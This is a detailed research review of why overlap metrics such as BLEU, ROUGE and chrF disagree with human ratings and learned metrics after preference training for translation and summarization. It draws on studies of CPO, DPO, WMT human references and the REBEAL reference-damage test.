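In translation out of English, CPO lowered the model's BLEU score by 4.84 points but raised its score on every learned metric. To judge how large these changes are, Xu and colleagues use a conversion that Kocmi and colleagues published in 2024. It estimates how often people would agree with a metric about which of two systems is better, given the difference between their scores. A BLEU difference of 3.35 points corresponds to 85 percent agreement, so someone who saw only the 4.84-point drop would have been fairly confident that CPO had made the model worse. The gain of 3.08 on KIWI-XXL corresponds to more than 90 percent agreement that the new model is better, so the two metrics support opposite conclusions and at least one must be wrong.

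BLEU fell in all five directions out of English, from 3.75 points for German to 6.06 for Czech. It fell in four of the five directions into English, by between 0.25 points for German and 2.23 for Chinese, but rose by about 2.7 for Icelandic. Without Icelandic, the average fall into English would be about 1.1 points instead of 0.4. A smaller ALMA model with seven billion parameters showed a similar pattern, losing 4.37 points out of English and gaining 0.28 into English.

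Human ratings exist for one direction, Chinese to English. Xu and colleagues drew 400 of the 1,875 test sentences and had four bilingual speakers rate 100 each on a scale from 0 to 6, without knowing which model had produced which translation. The average rose from 4.86 for ALMA to 5.16 after CPO, while BLEU for this direction fell from 25.46 to 23.23. The published win ratios, 62.5 percent for ALMA and 77.8 percent for the CPO model, count ties as wins for both. The two models tied on 40.3 percent of sentences. The CPO model's translation was better on 37.5 percent and worse on 22.2 percent, or roughly 150 sentences against 89, a gap that chance alone would very rarely produce.

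So in this translation direction, BLEU fell even though the human ratings improved. The ratings matter because they are independent of KIWI-XXL and XCOMET, which were also used to select the training pairs. But only one person rated each sentence, and nobody rated translations out of English, where BLEU fell most. For those five directions, the only evidence of improvement comes from learned metrics.

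### Did the losing references cause the fall?

For translation into English, KIWI-XXL scored the human translation lowest for more than half of the sentences, but BLEU hardly changed. BLEU dropped by almost five points for translation out of English, where ALMA had the lowest average scores and the dispreferred translation was therefore probably the model's own more often than the human one. This is the opposite of the expected pattern if BLEU fell because training pushed the model away from human translations.

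The quality line from the previous section predicts the falls no better. Measured by KIWI-XXL, the WMT references score 83.47 out of English, and CPO moved the model from 82.66 to 85.74, which increased its distance from the references by 1.46. Into English, the references score 80.10 and the distance grew by 0.93. The line therefore predicts a somewhat larger fall out of English, but the actual fall was 13 times as large. Measured by XCOMET, the distance grew by 1.11 out of English and 2.37 into English, so the line predicts a larger fall into English. Passing the references in quality may have contributed to the falls, but it can't explain why the fall was so much larger out of English.

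The other two training methods help explain the drop. Fine-tuning on the preferred translations uses no rejected texts, yet it lowered BLEU by 0.97 points for translation out of English. That loss must come from the wording of the preferred translations or from the extra training. CPO, which also pushes the model away from dispreferred translations, lost another 3.87 points. For translation into English, fine-tuning gained 0.71 points, and CPO scored 1.08 points below fine-tuning. Training on the contrast between preferred and dispreferred translations lowered BLEU in both directions, regardless of who wrote the dispreferred one.

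Plain DPO also contrasts preferred and rejected translations. It lowered BLEU by about a point for translation out of English and half a point for translation into English. Scores from learned metrics fell slightly too, so in this case the model with the lower BLEU score was no better and perhaps a little worse.

The main rival explanation for the drop in BLEU is a drift in style, though imitating GPT-4 would not have caused it. GPT-4 scored 33.23 BLEU when translating out of English, more than ALMA did before preference training, so a model that simply imitated it would have gained BLEU. CPO's model ended well below both of the systems that supplied its machine-written examples, so it must have developed habits of wording that neither of them had. Grammatical endings don't explain the drop either, because BLEU fell by about six points for both Czech, which is heavily inflected, and Chinese,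 which is hardly inflected at all.

Longer outputs could also have lowered BLEU, as they did for the sentence about Haiti. The CPO score tables do not separate longer translations from differently worded ones, so we do not know how much of the fall comes from length.

The test references were good enough for other metrics to detect the improvement. COMET-22 used the same references as BLEU and rose in both directions. BLEURT, an older neural metric that uses only the output and the reference, also rose, from 75.02 to 76.04 out of English and from 73.96 to 74.79 into English. If poor references had been the whole problem, these metrics should have fallen too. Unlike BLEU, they can credit a paraphrase. Under the heading "Stop Using BLEU", Xu and colleagues argue that BLEU still works for checking weak models but loses its value once models translate well in many different ways.

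The X-ALMA experiments, in which human translations were mostly on the preferred side, support the same reading. Xu and colleagues added the fine-tuning part of CPO's loss to DPO and to KTO, another preference method. On translations from English, the two resulting models scored almost the same on COMET-22 (90.2 and 90.3) but differed on BLEU (23.5 and 26.4). Both models were trained on the same pairs, so the BLEU difference of nearly three points comes from the method alone.

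The follow-up study *Is Preference Alignment Always the Best Option to Enhance LLM-Based Translation?* finds that CPO reliably beats fine-tuning on the metric used to choose the preference pairs, but that scores on other metrics can become unstable, with neural and word-overlap metrics in particular disagreeing. Conference slides from the consultancy Artefact (2024) list ALMA-13B-LoRA, GPT-4 and the human reference as the candidates, the same as in the original work. When the researchers took every candidate from the model being trained, performance was comparable. Most of CPO's benefit therefore does not seem to depend on having human translations to reject.

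### A run that rejected many human translations

In *Word Alignment as Preference for Machine Translation*, Wu, Nagata and colleagues (2024) trained a closely related model, ALMA-13B, on preference pairs in which the human translation was often the rejected one. They wanted to reduce omissions, where a translation leaves out part of the source, and hallucinations, where it adds something not in the source.

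Wu and colleagues used the human translations that ALMA had already been trained on as candidates, plus new translations by ChatGPT and DeepL, with Google Translate in place of DeepL for Icelandic. They scored each candidate with a word aligner, a program that matches words in a sentence to words in its translation. The score, called coverage, was the percentage of source words that the aligner could match to at least one word in the translation. The candidate with the highest coverage became the preferred translation and the one with the lowest became the dispreferred translation. They dropped pairs whose coverage differed by less than five points or whose meanings were too similar, which left 20,074 pairs for training. Most of the preferred translations came from ChatGPT, and a large share of the human translations were dispreferred.

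One losing human translation renders a Chinese phrase about a man called Fuller as "After the failure of the attempted coup," leaving out his name. Machine translations of such sentences tend to be more literal and more complete, which is what the aligner measures. But coverage is a narrow measure of quality, because a fluent human translation that merges two source words into one can lose to a clumsy translation that keeps both.

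After DPO on these pairs, BLEU barely moved. Wu and colleagues print averages of 30.46 before training and 30.59 after, with COMET going from 76.83 to 76.59. These do not match the ten directions in the same table, whose plain means are 33.34 and 33.44 for BLEU and 85.58 and 85.26 for COMET. On either calculation BLEU rises slightly and COMET falls slightly, which looks like another disagreement between the two kinds of metric. Splitting the results by direction removes most of it:

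| Direction | BLEU before | BLEU after | COMET before | COMET after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Into English | 35.28 | 36.08 | 84.36 | 84.55 |
| Out of English | 31.39 | 30.79 | 86.80 | 85.97 |

BLEU and COMET both rose for translation into English and fell for translation from English. The only exceptions were Chinese to English and Russian to English, where BLEU fell by less than 0.3 points and COMET rose slightly. Icelandic to English had the largest BLEU gain, 2.39 points, which was close to its gain under CPO.

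A separate comparison is stronger evidence against the idea that using human texts as rejected examples must lower BLEU. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of ALMA on only the rejected translations and another on only the preferred ones. The copy trained on rejected translations had the lower BLEU score on both difficult and easy sentences. It should have had the higher score if the rejected texts resembled the test references because people wrote so many of them. Apparently the completeness of the training translations mattered more to BLEU than whether a human or a machine had written them.

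Human judges did see an improvement, though only on sentences where the original model had scored poorly. For Chinese to English, Wu and colleagues selected the 100 test sentences on which ALMA, the original model, had its lowest COMET scores. Three bilingual volunteers compared the outputs without knowing which model had produced them. They preferred the trained model's translation in 39.7 percent of cases and the original's in 11.3 percent. The share of translations with no omission rose from 56 to 80 percent, and the share with no hallucination from 64 to about 76 percent. BLEU on these sentences also rose, from 1.95 to 4.62.

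The test sentences were chosen because one system failed on them, which favors the new model. Some of those failures were due to chance, so any other system will usually do better on the same sentences. The drop in omissions is large enough that this effect is unlikely to explain all of it, but the result can't be extended to the whole test set.

Taken with the CPO results, this run suggests that the training method affects BLEU more than who wrote the rejected texts. Plain DPO shifted BLEU by about a point or less on average in both studies, even though the pairs came from different sources and were selected by different rules. CPO shifted it by almost five points when translating out of English.

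### Reddit summaries in 2020

The gap between overlap scores and human preference after preference training predates DPO. Stiennon and colleagues had labelers compare model summaries with those written by the Reddit posters themselves. Labelers preferred the summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on human feedback 61 percent of the time, compared with 43 percent for a model ten times larger that was trained only to imitate the posters' summaries.

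Length accounts for part of this. Stiennon and colleagues had kept only posts whose own summaries were 24 to 48 tokens long (tokens are words or pieces of words), and within that limit the feedback-trained models learned to write longer summaries, which labelers liked. To correct for length, they fitted a logistic regression, a formula that predicts which summary a labeler will choose, based on which models wrote the summaries and the logarithm of the ratio of their lengths. Setting that logarithm to zero gives the expected preference for summaries of equal length. With this correction, the feedback-trained models' win rates fell by about five percentage points, but the larger model, with 6.7 billion parameters, still beat the posters' summaries about 65 percent of the time. Length explained about a third of its advantage over the imitation-trained model of the same size.

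Labelers also rated individual summaries on a seven-point scale. The larger feedback-trained model received the top mark for overall quality 45 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for the imitation-trained model and 23 percent for the posters' own summaries. The biggest difference was in coverage, which is how much of the post's important information the summary included.

ROUGE scores on the Reddit posts reflected none of this. The feedback-trained models scored slightly lower than the imitation-trained ones when every model always output its most likely next word, the setting used in the human comparisons. When the models sampled words more randomly, the feedback-trained models scored higher. Whether feedback training raised or lowered ROUGE therefore depended on a setting unrelated to the references.

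This kind of reinforcement learning also never trains the summarizer directly on the rejected texts. It can move the summarizer away from the posters' style only through the reward model's score. This is another reason not to attribute the lower ROUGE to simple avoidance of rejected references.

Stiennon and colleagues then tested the metric on individual pairs of summaries. They measured how often a metric's choice matched a labeler's, where random guessing would match half the time. Both summaries in a pair came from the same model, so differences in overall quality between models did not affect the comparison. The columns show which model wrote the pairs.

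| Judge | 1.3B, imitation | 6.7B, imitation | 6.7B, feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another labeler | 68.6% | 70.8% | 60.4% |
| 6.7B reward model | 70.8% | 69.7% | 62.3% |
| Longer summary wins | 54.4% | 56.9% | 55.8% |
| Likelier under the 6.7B imitation model | 61.9% | 54.3% | 47.3% |
| ROUGE | 57.7% | 56.9% | 49.9% |

ROUGE had weakly predicted which summaries labelers preferred, but it did not predict their preferences among the feedback-trained model's summaries. Some of the drop reflects harder comparisons, because labelers also agreed less with one another about these summaries, although the agreement figure has a standard error of 5.9 points. Difficulty can't explain all of it, because the reward model stayed well above chance on the same pairs, and even picking the longer summary worked better than ROUGE.

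The imitation model's probabilities roughly measure how much a summary resembles the posters' writing. On the feedback-trained model's output, they also ended up slightly below chance. But longer summaries automatically have lower probabilities, so this result partly reflects the preference for length.

This test compares summaries from the same model, so it does not directly measure how often ROUGE would rank a trained model below its starting model. On news articles, ROUGE did rank the Reddit-trained summarizers that learned from feedback above those that learned by imitation, as labelers did. One possible reason is that the feedback-trained models wrote longer summaries, which had more chances to match the references. At 6.7 billion parameters, their summaries averaged 175 characters, compared with 127 for the imitation-trained ones and 314 for the references.

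### A recent chatbot run

Overlap can also fall when the references are the preferred answers and the model has not clearly improved. In *Direct Preference Optimization for Chatbot Fine-Tuning*, Yu, Qiu and Fu (2026) trained a seven-billion-parameter chatbot on 11,000 pairs from UltraFeedback. They asked it 100 questions from WebGPT Comparisons, which has two scored answers to each question, and used the higher-scored answer as the reference.

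ROUGE-L F1 fell from 0.280 to 0.204 after preference training. Recall fell from 0.42 to 0.27 and precision from 0.27 to 0.21. The larger drop in recall would be consistent with shorter answers. BLEU was almost zero before and after training. Cosine similarity, which compares numerical representations of two texts, stayed at 0.960.

Yu and colleagues read the answers themselves and found no significant improvement on these factual questions. For some conversational requests, such as advice for someone learning to code, they preferred the trained model's replies, but they give only a few examples and knew which model had written each reply. The training was also unstable, with the loss jumping to 33.7 at one point. A lower ROUGE score in this case could reflect shorter answers, a change of style or real damage, and the human check was too small to show which.

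## How often are human references worse than the outputs they judge, and do metrics notice?

In translation, references are now often, but far from always, worse than the outputs they are used to judge. In 2025, at least one machine system outscored the professional human translation in nine of the fifteen language pairs where the WMT competition could compare them. WMT can make this comparison because its raters score the human reference as if it were another system's entry.

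It is harder to establish how metrics behave when a reference is wrong. Kim and colleagues built REBEAL, a controlled test in which they damaged references on purpose. Its most striking result is about wrong names, but the paper's appendices contain reasons to doubt it.

### Where references rank

Kim and colleagues first collected the WMT results from 2022 to 2024 that used MQM (Multidimensional Quality Metrics), in which trained annotators mark each error in a translation and its severity. A minor error usually adds one point and a major error five, so lower scores are better. The table shows average points per segment (a sentence or short passage). English–German had two references in 2022 and 2024, and the table includes only the better one.

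| Year and pair | Reference's rank | Segments with an error | Reference | Best system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 English–German | 1 of 16 | 30.3% | 0.64 | 0.79 |
| 2022 English–Russian | 1 of 16 | 40.5% | 1.22 | 1.47 |
| 2022 English–Chinese | 1 of 13 | 86.2% | 1.42 | 1.57 |
| 2023 English–German | 1 of 13 | 58.9% | 3.09 | 3.81 |
| 2023 Hebrew–English | 1 of 13 | 30.2% | 1.18 | 1.33 |
| 2023 Chinese–English | 12 of 16 | 86.7% | 4.86 | 2.10 |
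| 2024 English–German | 6 of 19 | 41.9% | 1.96 | 1.69 |
| 2024 English–Spanish | 8 of 15 | 18.6% | 0.55 | 0.12 |
| 2024 Japanese–Chinese | 2 of 15 | 31.8% | 1.38 | 1.25 |

The reference came first in five of the six pairs from 2022 and 2023, and in none of the three from 2024. Only English–German appears in all three years, so the apparent trend rests mostly on comparisons between different language pairs. The 2024 margins are also small. The Japanese–Chinese margin is 0.13 points, equivalent to one minor error in about eight segments, and Kim and colleagues do not test whether such differences could be due to chance. The 2023 Chinese–English reference is a much clearer case of a reference being worse, since it trailed the best system by more than half a major error per segment.

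The share of segments with an error is a poor guide to whether the reference is worse than the systems. That share ranges from 19 to 87 percent. The 2022 English–Chinese reference had errors in 86 percent of its segments and still ranked first, while the 2024 English–Spanish reference had errors in 19 percent and ranked eighth. Three people annotated each English–Chinese segment, compared with one for each of the other language pairs, so they had more chances to find an error.

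The references do better in WMT's own report, *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2024), which places the human reference in the winning cluster for seven of eleven language pairs. A cluster is a group of entries that significance tests cannot cleanly separate, so a reference can score slightly below the best system and still be in the winning cluster.

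*Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports the following year's results. For most language pairs, raters used Error Span Annotation (ESA), in which they mark errors as minor or major and then score the segment from 0 to 100. For Japanese–Chinese and English–Korean, they used MQM. The report prints MQM scores as negative numbers, so higher is better throughout the table.

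| Pair | Reference | Best system | Raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| English–Icelandic | 87.5 | 77.6 | translation professionals |
| English–Estonian | 83.1 | 78.8 | translation professionals |
| English–Japanese | 89.2 | 85.8 | translation professionals |
| English–Egyptian Arabic | 78.5 | 77.0 | paid crowd |
| Japanese–Chinese (MQM) | −3.5 | −4.4 | translation professionals |
| English–Korean (MQM) | −1.9 | −2.5 | translation professionals |
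| English–Maasai | 9.6 | 9.8 | paid crowd |
| English–Bhojpuri | 92.6 | 94.9 | paid crowd |
| Czech–Ukrainian | 90.1 | 92.9 | university group |
| English–Ukrainian | 87.3 | 90.3 | paid crowd |
| English–Czech | 84.5 | 88.7 | university group |
| English–Serbian | 88.7 | 94.2 | paid crowd |
| English–Chinese | 82.1 | 88.4 | translation professionals |
| Czech–German | 82.8 | 90.7 | university group |
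| English–Russian | 70.5 | 83.4 | paid crowd |

The reference was in the winning cluster for the first six pairs and outside it for the other nine. For Korean, it shared the cluster with two systems. The widest human lead was 9.9 points, in Icelandic, though the report's discussion gives 20, which does not match its table. The widest machine lead was 12.9 points, in Russian. In Maasai, the human and machine translations both scored so low that their order means little.

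Kim and colleagues published in late 2026, but their census stops at 2024. In 2025, the human reference ranked first in both language pairs that WMT rated with MQM, up from second in Japanese–Chinese. This contradicts the claim in the paper's subtitle that human references are no longer the best translation. The 2025 organizers chose many source documents because a model predicted they would be hard to translate, which may have favoured the humans. Newer systems have since replaced the ones tested, so the human references may have lost some of these leads.

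### The reference's rank depends on the rater

Translation professionals rated six of the fifteen language pairs in 2025, and the reference reached the winning cluster in five of them. The paid crowd and the university group, a mix of linguists, annotators, researchers and students, rated the other nine, and the reference reached the winning cluster only in Egyptian Arabic. Language could explain some of this difference, since most systems did badly in Icelandic and Estonian, which both had professional raters. But the pattern is strong enough to suggest that less specialized raters may miss what is good about a human translation or what is wrong with a machine one.

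*Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (Popov, Negodin and colleagues, 2026) tests this more directly by re-rating older WMT data. Two new groups rated the human reference and the seven top systems on 497 segments of the 2024 English–Russian test. One group was bilingual evaluators using ESA, the protocol WMT had used. The other was 13 professional translators using RATE, a protocol with five severity levels and separate scores for accuracy and fluency. The table compares their results with WMT's original ratings of the same segments. "Error points" weights major errors five times as heavily as minor ones.

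| Raters | Median time per translation | Errors found per segment | Reference's rank, overall score | Reference's rank, error points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMT's original raters | 34 seconds | 0.65 | 3 of 8 | 1 of 8 |
| Bilingual evaluators | 2.5 minutes | 3.34 | 3 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Professional translators | 6.3 minutes | 4.66 | 1 of 8 | 3 of 8 |

The same human translation ranked from first to fourth. The professionals found seven times as many errors per segment as WMT's raters. By their error counts, two systems, Dubformer and Claude 3.5, were better than the reference. By their overall score, the average of accuracy and fluency, the reference was level with Dubformer at the top (83.94 and 83.87). Popov and colleagues conclude that the best systems may have surpassed human translators in accuracy but are still less fluent. Most of the team work at Yandex, whose system was among the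 seven but finished below the reference on both of the professionals' measures.

This split is relevant to preference training, which often made outputs more complete in the runs described earlier. A model that becomes more accurate this way can make fewer errors than a reference that is still better written, and a single overlap score cannot distinguish accuracy from writing quality.

Speed may be part of the problem with the 2025 ratings too. The English–Ukrainian raters spent an average of 23 seconds per segment, about a third of a second per source word. For Serbian, a translation researcher found that the official raters had left some nonexistent words unmarked and marked some correct passages as errors. The researcher then re-rated nine of the translations on 40 documents and concluded that the official scores may have underestimated the human translation. In the re-rating, the human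 translation was still clearly worse than Gemini 2.5 Pro's and comparable with those of two other leading systems.

The Serbian exercise also recorded passages that depart from the source's wording but keep its meaning and sound completely natural, which error marking ignores. These made up about 4.2 percent of the words in the human translation and 3.5 percent in Gemini's. GemTrans, a mid-ranked system with many grammatical errors, had the highest share, at 5.7 percent. Machines can therefore write idiomatically too, but a scheme that only subtracts points for errors gives neither human nor machine translations credit for it.

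Weak references are not easy to find with automatic judges. The WMT organizers had two language models, GPT-4.1 and Command A, score the human references in thirteen language pairs without seeing any other translation. The Russian (69.7), Icelandic (72.9) and Egyptian Arabic (73.0) references had the lowest averages. Human raters also ranked the Russian reference low, but they ranked the Icelandic and Arabic ones first. The Ukrainian reference had the highest average, 84.0, but human raters scored six systems above it. Scores for different languages aren't strictly comparable, but a developer who used them to decide which references to replace would have replaced the Icelandic and Arabic ones before the Ukrainian one.

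In 2026 WMT largely stopped using ordinary human references. Any references for that year's data are machine translations that people corrected or that automatic methods selected and reviewed (WMT, 2026). Ten language pairs had no reference that a person had written or corrected. The substitute references from *In the Blind* for these pairs also went through the human evaluation, and their scores show that a reference can be worse than the outputs it judges even when no person wrote it. References that the selection method took from a leading general-purpose model scored within two ESA points of the strongest systems, but those it took from a specialized open translation model scored 14 to 17 points lower.

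Even so, chrF, a metric that counts shared runs of characters, ranked systems well with these references. On 1,363 segments that also had a human translation, its ranking of 30 systems had a Kendall's tau with the human ranking of 0.83 using the substitute references and 0.82 using the human translations. As with the earlier system-level results, this does not show that chrF can order a trained model and its starting model correctly.

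### Damaging references on purpose

Kim and colleagues tested how metrics respond to a bad reference by keeping each translation fixed and changing only the reference. They started from human-corrected translations of English texts into German, Chinese and Korean, with 705 segments per language, and made seven damaged versions of the references. Native speakers compared a sample of the clean and damaged references in pairs. They preferred the clean version 99.8 percent of the time and called the rest ties.

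The study uses two measures. Let M be a metric, hᵢ the translation of segment i, rᵢ the clean reference and r̃ᵢ the damaged one. The violation rate ν is the share of the N segments in which the damaged reference gives the translation a higher score. The robustness gap Δ is the average drop in score when the damaged reference replaces the clean one:

$$\nu = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\big[M(h_i, r_i) < M(h_i, \tilde r_i)\big], \qquad \Delta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[M(h_i, r_i) - M(h_i, \tilde r_i)\big]$$

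The symbol 𝟙 equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. A negative Δ means damage raised the score on average. Three of the eight metrics in the study are reference-free and serve only as a baseline. The table gives violation rates, averaged over the three languages, for chrF and two learned metrics, XCOMET and MetricX-24, both used with the reference here.

| Damage to the reference | chrF | XCOMET | MetricX-24 |
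|---|---|---|---|
| Scrambled or missing letters in some words | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Pieces of the English source left untranslated | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| A translation into a different language | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| The neighbouring segment instead | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| The neighbouring segment added at the end | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| A negation added or removed | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
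| Names replaced by other names | 0.98 | 0.27 | 0.23 |

The measures show whether a metric distinguishes a clean reference from a damaged one, not whether it scores the translation fairly, so a low violation rate can be misleading. When the reference was in the wrong language, chrF scored the same translation 40 points lower on average. This counts as a perfect result because the clean reference always produced a higher score, even though the translation was as good as before. MetricX-24's score changed by only 0.78 on its 25-point scale. Kim and colleagues treat this tolerance of an unrelated language as a weakness of learned metrics, yet they also argue that a robust metric should disregard such a reference, and the score of a metric that did so would barely change. A Chinese reference can still carry the right meaning for judging a German translation.

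### The 43-point rise from swapped names

When names in the references were swapped, chrF scores rose by 43.3 points on average, on a scale from 0 to 100. Taken literally, this means a correct translation matches a reference far better once the reference has the wrong names in it. That is very hard to believe, because replacing a name can create new matches only by accident. In the paper's illustration, "Vicente Siso's painting is exhibited" becomes "Pablo Picasso's painting is exhibited". A translation identical to the original reference shares all five words with it but only three with the altered one, so its single-word F1 falls from 1 to 0.6.

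More likely, the swapped references began as a different text from the clean ones, perhaps a machine translation close to the one under test. The paper's German example supports this. The English source is about how long a device runs on a full charge and contains no name. The clean reference is "habe ich eine Laufzeit von etwa 4 Stunden", but the version with a swapped name is a different translation, "Weber aufgeladen hält es ungefähr 4 Stunden". "Weber" probably replaced "Voll" ("fully"), which the program that searched for names must have mistaken for a name.

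The results by number of names also fit the explanation that the references started out unusually close to the scored translation. chrF rose by 49.3 points in segments with few names to replace, 43.3 in segments with more, and 32.5 in those with the most. If wrong names had caused the rise, it should have been larger in segments with more of them. It was smaller, as expected if each wrong name reduced an already close match. Kim and colleagues don't specify which translation they scored, so this explanation can't be confirmed or ruled out from the published description.

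Closer wording would also raise scores from the learned metrics, XCOMET and MetricX-24, so their violation rates of 0.27 and 0.23 are probably too high. Even at face value, these rates do not support the paper's statement that no metric detects a swapped name, because both metrics usually gave the translation a lower score when the names were wrong. The rates rose to 0.38 and 0.30 for segments with the fewest names, but a different starting text would also distort the results most in those segments.

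Wrong names occur in real references. In the three WMT datasets that list them as a separate kind of error, they made up 2.6, 7.4 and 14.7 percent of the errors in references, and 87 percent of the affected segments had only one wrong name. It is still unclear how much such an error misleads a metric.

### Effects on the ranking of systems

Kim and colleagues also ranked nine translation systems with clean and with damaged references and counted how many of the 36 possible pairs changed order. For five of the seven kinds of damage, at most two pairs did. The other two kinds disturbed different metrics:

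| Metric | Names replaced | Wrong language |
|---|---|---|
| chrF | 6–8 pairs | 0–1 pairs |
| BERTScore | 5–7 pairs | 0–1 pairs |
| UniTE | 4–5 pairs | 3–4 pairs |
| XCOMET | 2–3 pairs | 3–4 pairs |
| MetricX-24 | 1–3 pairs | 3–4 pairs |

BERTScore compares numerical representations of the words in two texts, and UniTE is an older learned metric. The ranges cover the three languages.

The largest figure, eight of 36 pairs reordered, comes from swapping names in the references, but it may have little to do with names. References that resemble one system's wording would favour that system and others like it. The paper also claims that damaging the references changes which system ranks first, but it reports only how many pairs were reordered, not which ones.

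In the wrong-language column, chrF ranked the nine German systems in exactly the same order with Chinese or Korean references as with German ones. This is puzzling, because a German translation shares little with a Chinese or Korean reference beyond digits and a few names in Latin letters. The result would make sense if the ranking test replaced only some of the references, but the paper does not give a proportion.

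The mild effect of the other five kinds of damage is more believable because it matches the arithmetic of the quality line. Such damage still lowers the scores themselves, which matters when comparing a score with an absolute target or with a score from a different set of references.

### Errors that nobody planted

Another test in REBEAL uses real mistakes. The 2024 English–German data has two human references, A and B. Kim and colleagues scored B as if it were a system's output, with A as the reference, and kept only the 288 segments in which annotators found no error in B. A was also error-free in 73 of these segments and flawed in the other 215. They report average scores and Spearman correlations with MQM for each group. CometKiwi, a reference-free metric, is the control because it never uses A.

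| Metric | Average, A clean | Average, A flawed | Correlation, A clean | Correlation, A flawed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| chrF | 59.9 | 52.2 | 0.14 | −0.16 |
| XCOMET | 0.961 | 0.910 | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| CometKiwi | 0.963 | 0.895 | 0.34 | 0.27 |

XCOMET's averages and correlations fell, but CometKiwi's fell by about as much. The segments where A has errors must therefore be harder for some reason other than the flawed references, which could also explain the fall in chrF's average. The main evidence that flawed references mislead chrF is that its correlation changed sign, while MetricX-24's fell only from 0.26 to 0.24.

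However, the correlations are undefined as described, because every translation in this test is free of annotated errors and so has the same MQM score. The published values must involve other MQM scores, perhaps those of machine systems on the same segments, but Kim and colleagues do not say which. The group sizes are also odd. In the census, A has errors in 47.6 percent of the 487 segments, or about 232. If B is clean in 215 of those, only about 17 are left among the 199 segments where B has errors. One would expect A to have errors more often where B does, because a sentence that is hard for one translator is often hard for another. Kim and colleagues offer this test only to corroborate the controlled results, and these gaps prevent it from doing so.

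### Repairs and remaining gaps

Kim and colleagues tried to repair the metrics by combining each learned metric with its reference-free counterpart. Averaging the two scores left every violation rate unchanged, because the reference-free score is the same under both references and cancels out. Taking the lower of the two scores reduced XCOMET's violation rate for swapped names from 0.38 to 0.21, but only by ignoring the reference in more than half of the segments. A large disagreement between the two scores revealed untranslated fragments and mismatched sentences, but it was no better than chance at detecting swapped names.

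They suspect that metrics could learn to check names against the source, because a translation model seems able to. They gave Qwen3.5-27B, an open language model, each English text with a clean or a damaged reference and measured how far its translation moved from the clean reference, in edits per hundred words. Swapped names moved it by 1.4 edits, while every other kind of damage moved it by 23 to 25. But adding or removing a single negation moved it almost as far as using a reference in another language. The measure seems to depend on something other than the amount of damage, which weakens the comparison with names.

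The test also leaves out most of the errors in real references, since its seven kinds of damage cover a median of 37.6 percent of those that WMT's annotators marked. Style and fluency errors are the largest group left out, followed by ordinary mistranslations, which are more often serious. Each damaged reference has only one kind of fault, though real references can have several. All the source texts are in English.

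A more important omission for preference-trained models is that REBEAL includes no references that are correct but worse than the output, such as one that leaves an abbreviation unexplained or a summary that skips a useful detail. All seven of its kinds of damage make the reference wrong. A metric could therefore have a violation rate of zero on all seven tests and still penalize a model for writing something better.

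## How closely do reference-based scores follow human judgement?

BLEU, ROUGE and METEOR sometimes rank systems much as people do, but their scores can also be almost unrelated to human ratings, depending on the task, the quality of the references and the systems compared. High correlations mostly come from samples that mix strong systems with weak ones, so they are weak evidence that a metric can correctly rank a preference-trained model against its starting model.

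### News summaries with poor references

The faults in REBEAL's references were deliberate, but news summarization has references that are poor to begin with. One standard dataset, CNN/DailyMail, uses the news sites' own highlights as references. Another, XSUM, uses the bold opening of each BBC article and removes it from the article, so the reference can contain facts that the remaining text doesn't mention.

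Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization*, compared ten language models with Pegasus and BRIO, two older summarizers fine-tuned on references of this kind. The models date from 2022 or earlier, so their ranking is out of date, but the results on metrics are still useful. For 100 articles from each dataset, three crowd workers judged whether each summary was faithful to the article (yes or no) and scored its coherence and relevance from 1 to 5. They rated the references in the same way. The table compares the references with summaries by Instruct Davinci, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, which was given no examples. It also gives each metric's system-level τ with the human ratings.

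| | Faithfulness | Coherence | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| **CNN/DailyMail** | | | |
| Rating of the references | 0.84 | 3.20 | 3.94 |
| Rating of Instruct Davinci | 0.99 | 4.15 | 4.60 |
| τ of ROUGE-L | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.72 |
| τ of METEOR | 0.58 | 0.37 | 0.66 |
| **XSUM** | | | |
| Rating of the references | 0.37 | 4.13 | 3.00 |
| Rating of Instruct Davinci | 0.97 | 4.41 | 4.28 |
| τ of ROUGE-L | −0.27 | 0.71 | 0.30 |
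| τ of METEOR | −0.22 | 0.68 | 0.38 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the metrics match human ratings best on the qualities the references have. XSUM references are coherent but mostly unfaithful, and ROUGE-L tracked the ratings of coherence well but did not track those of faithfulness at all.

The ratings of individual systems suggest how this happens. When Instruct Davinci was given five XSUM references as examples, its coherence rose from 4.41 to 4.83 but its faithfulness fell from 0.97 to 0.77. Pegasus and BRIO, which were trained on thousands of such references, scored only 0.57 and 0.58 for faithfulness. Systems that imitated the references apparently learned to add unsupported details, as the references do, and ROUGE-L gives higher scores to summaries that resemble the references.

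The negative correlation is based on little data. Several models appear twice, with and without examples in the prompt, and counting these as separate systems gives 18 for CNN/DailyMail and 17 for XSUM. With 17 systems there are 136 pairs, and a τ of −0.27 means that ROUGE-L put about 50 in the same order as people and 86 in the opposite order. Two unrelated rankings of 17 systems would produce a τ at least this far from zero about one time in eight. The result is good evidence that ROUGE-L failed to track faithfulness, but weak evidence that it systematically favored unfaithful systems.

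The human ratings also made it impossible for any metric to closely match both faithfulness and coherence. In the published averages, the two criteria ranked the 17 systems in almost unrelated orders, with a τ of about −0.09. A metric that follows coherence as closely as ROUGE-L did could not have had a τ above about 0.2 for faithfulness. A reported "correlation with human judgement" therefore means little unless the study names the criterion.

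### What changed with better references

Zhang and colleagues then paid six freelance writers to summarize 50 articles from each dataset, with three writers for each article. Crowd workers rated 100 of these summaries at 0.93 for faithfulness, 4.39 for coherence and 4.26 for relevance, far above their ratings of the original references. ROUGE-L's correlation with faithfulness on XSUM changed from negative to clearly positive when the freelancers' summaries were used as references.

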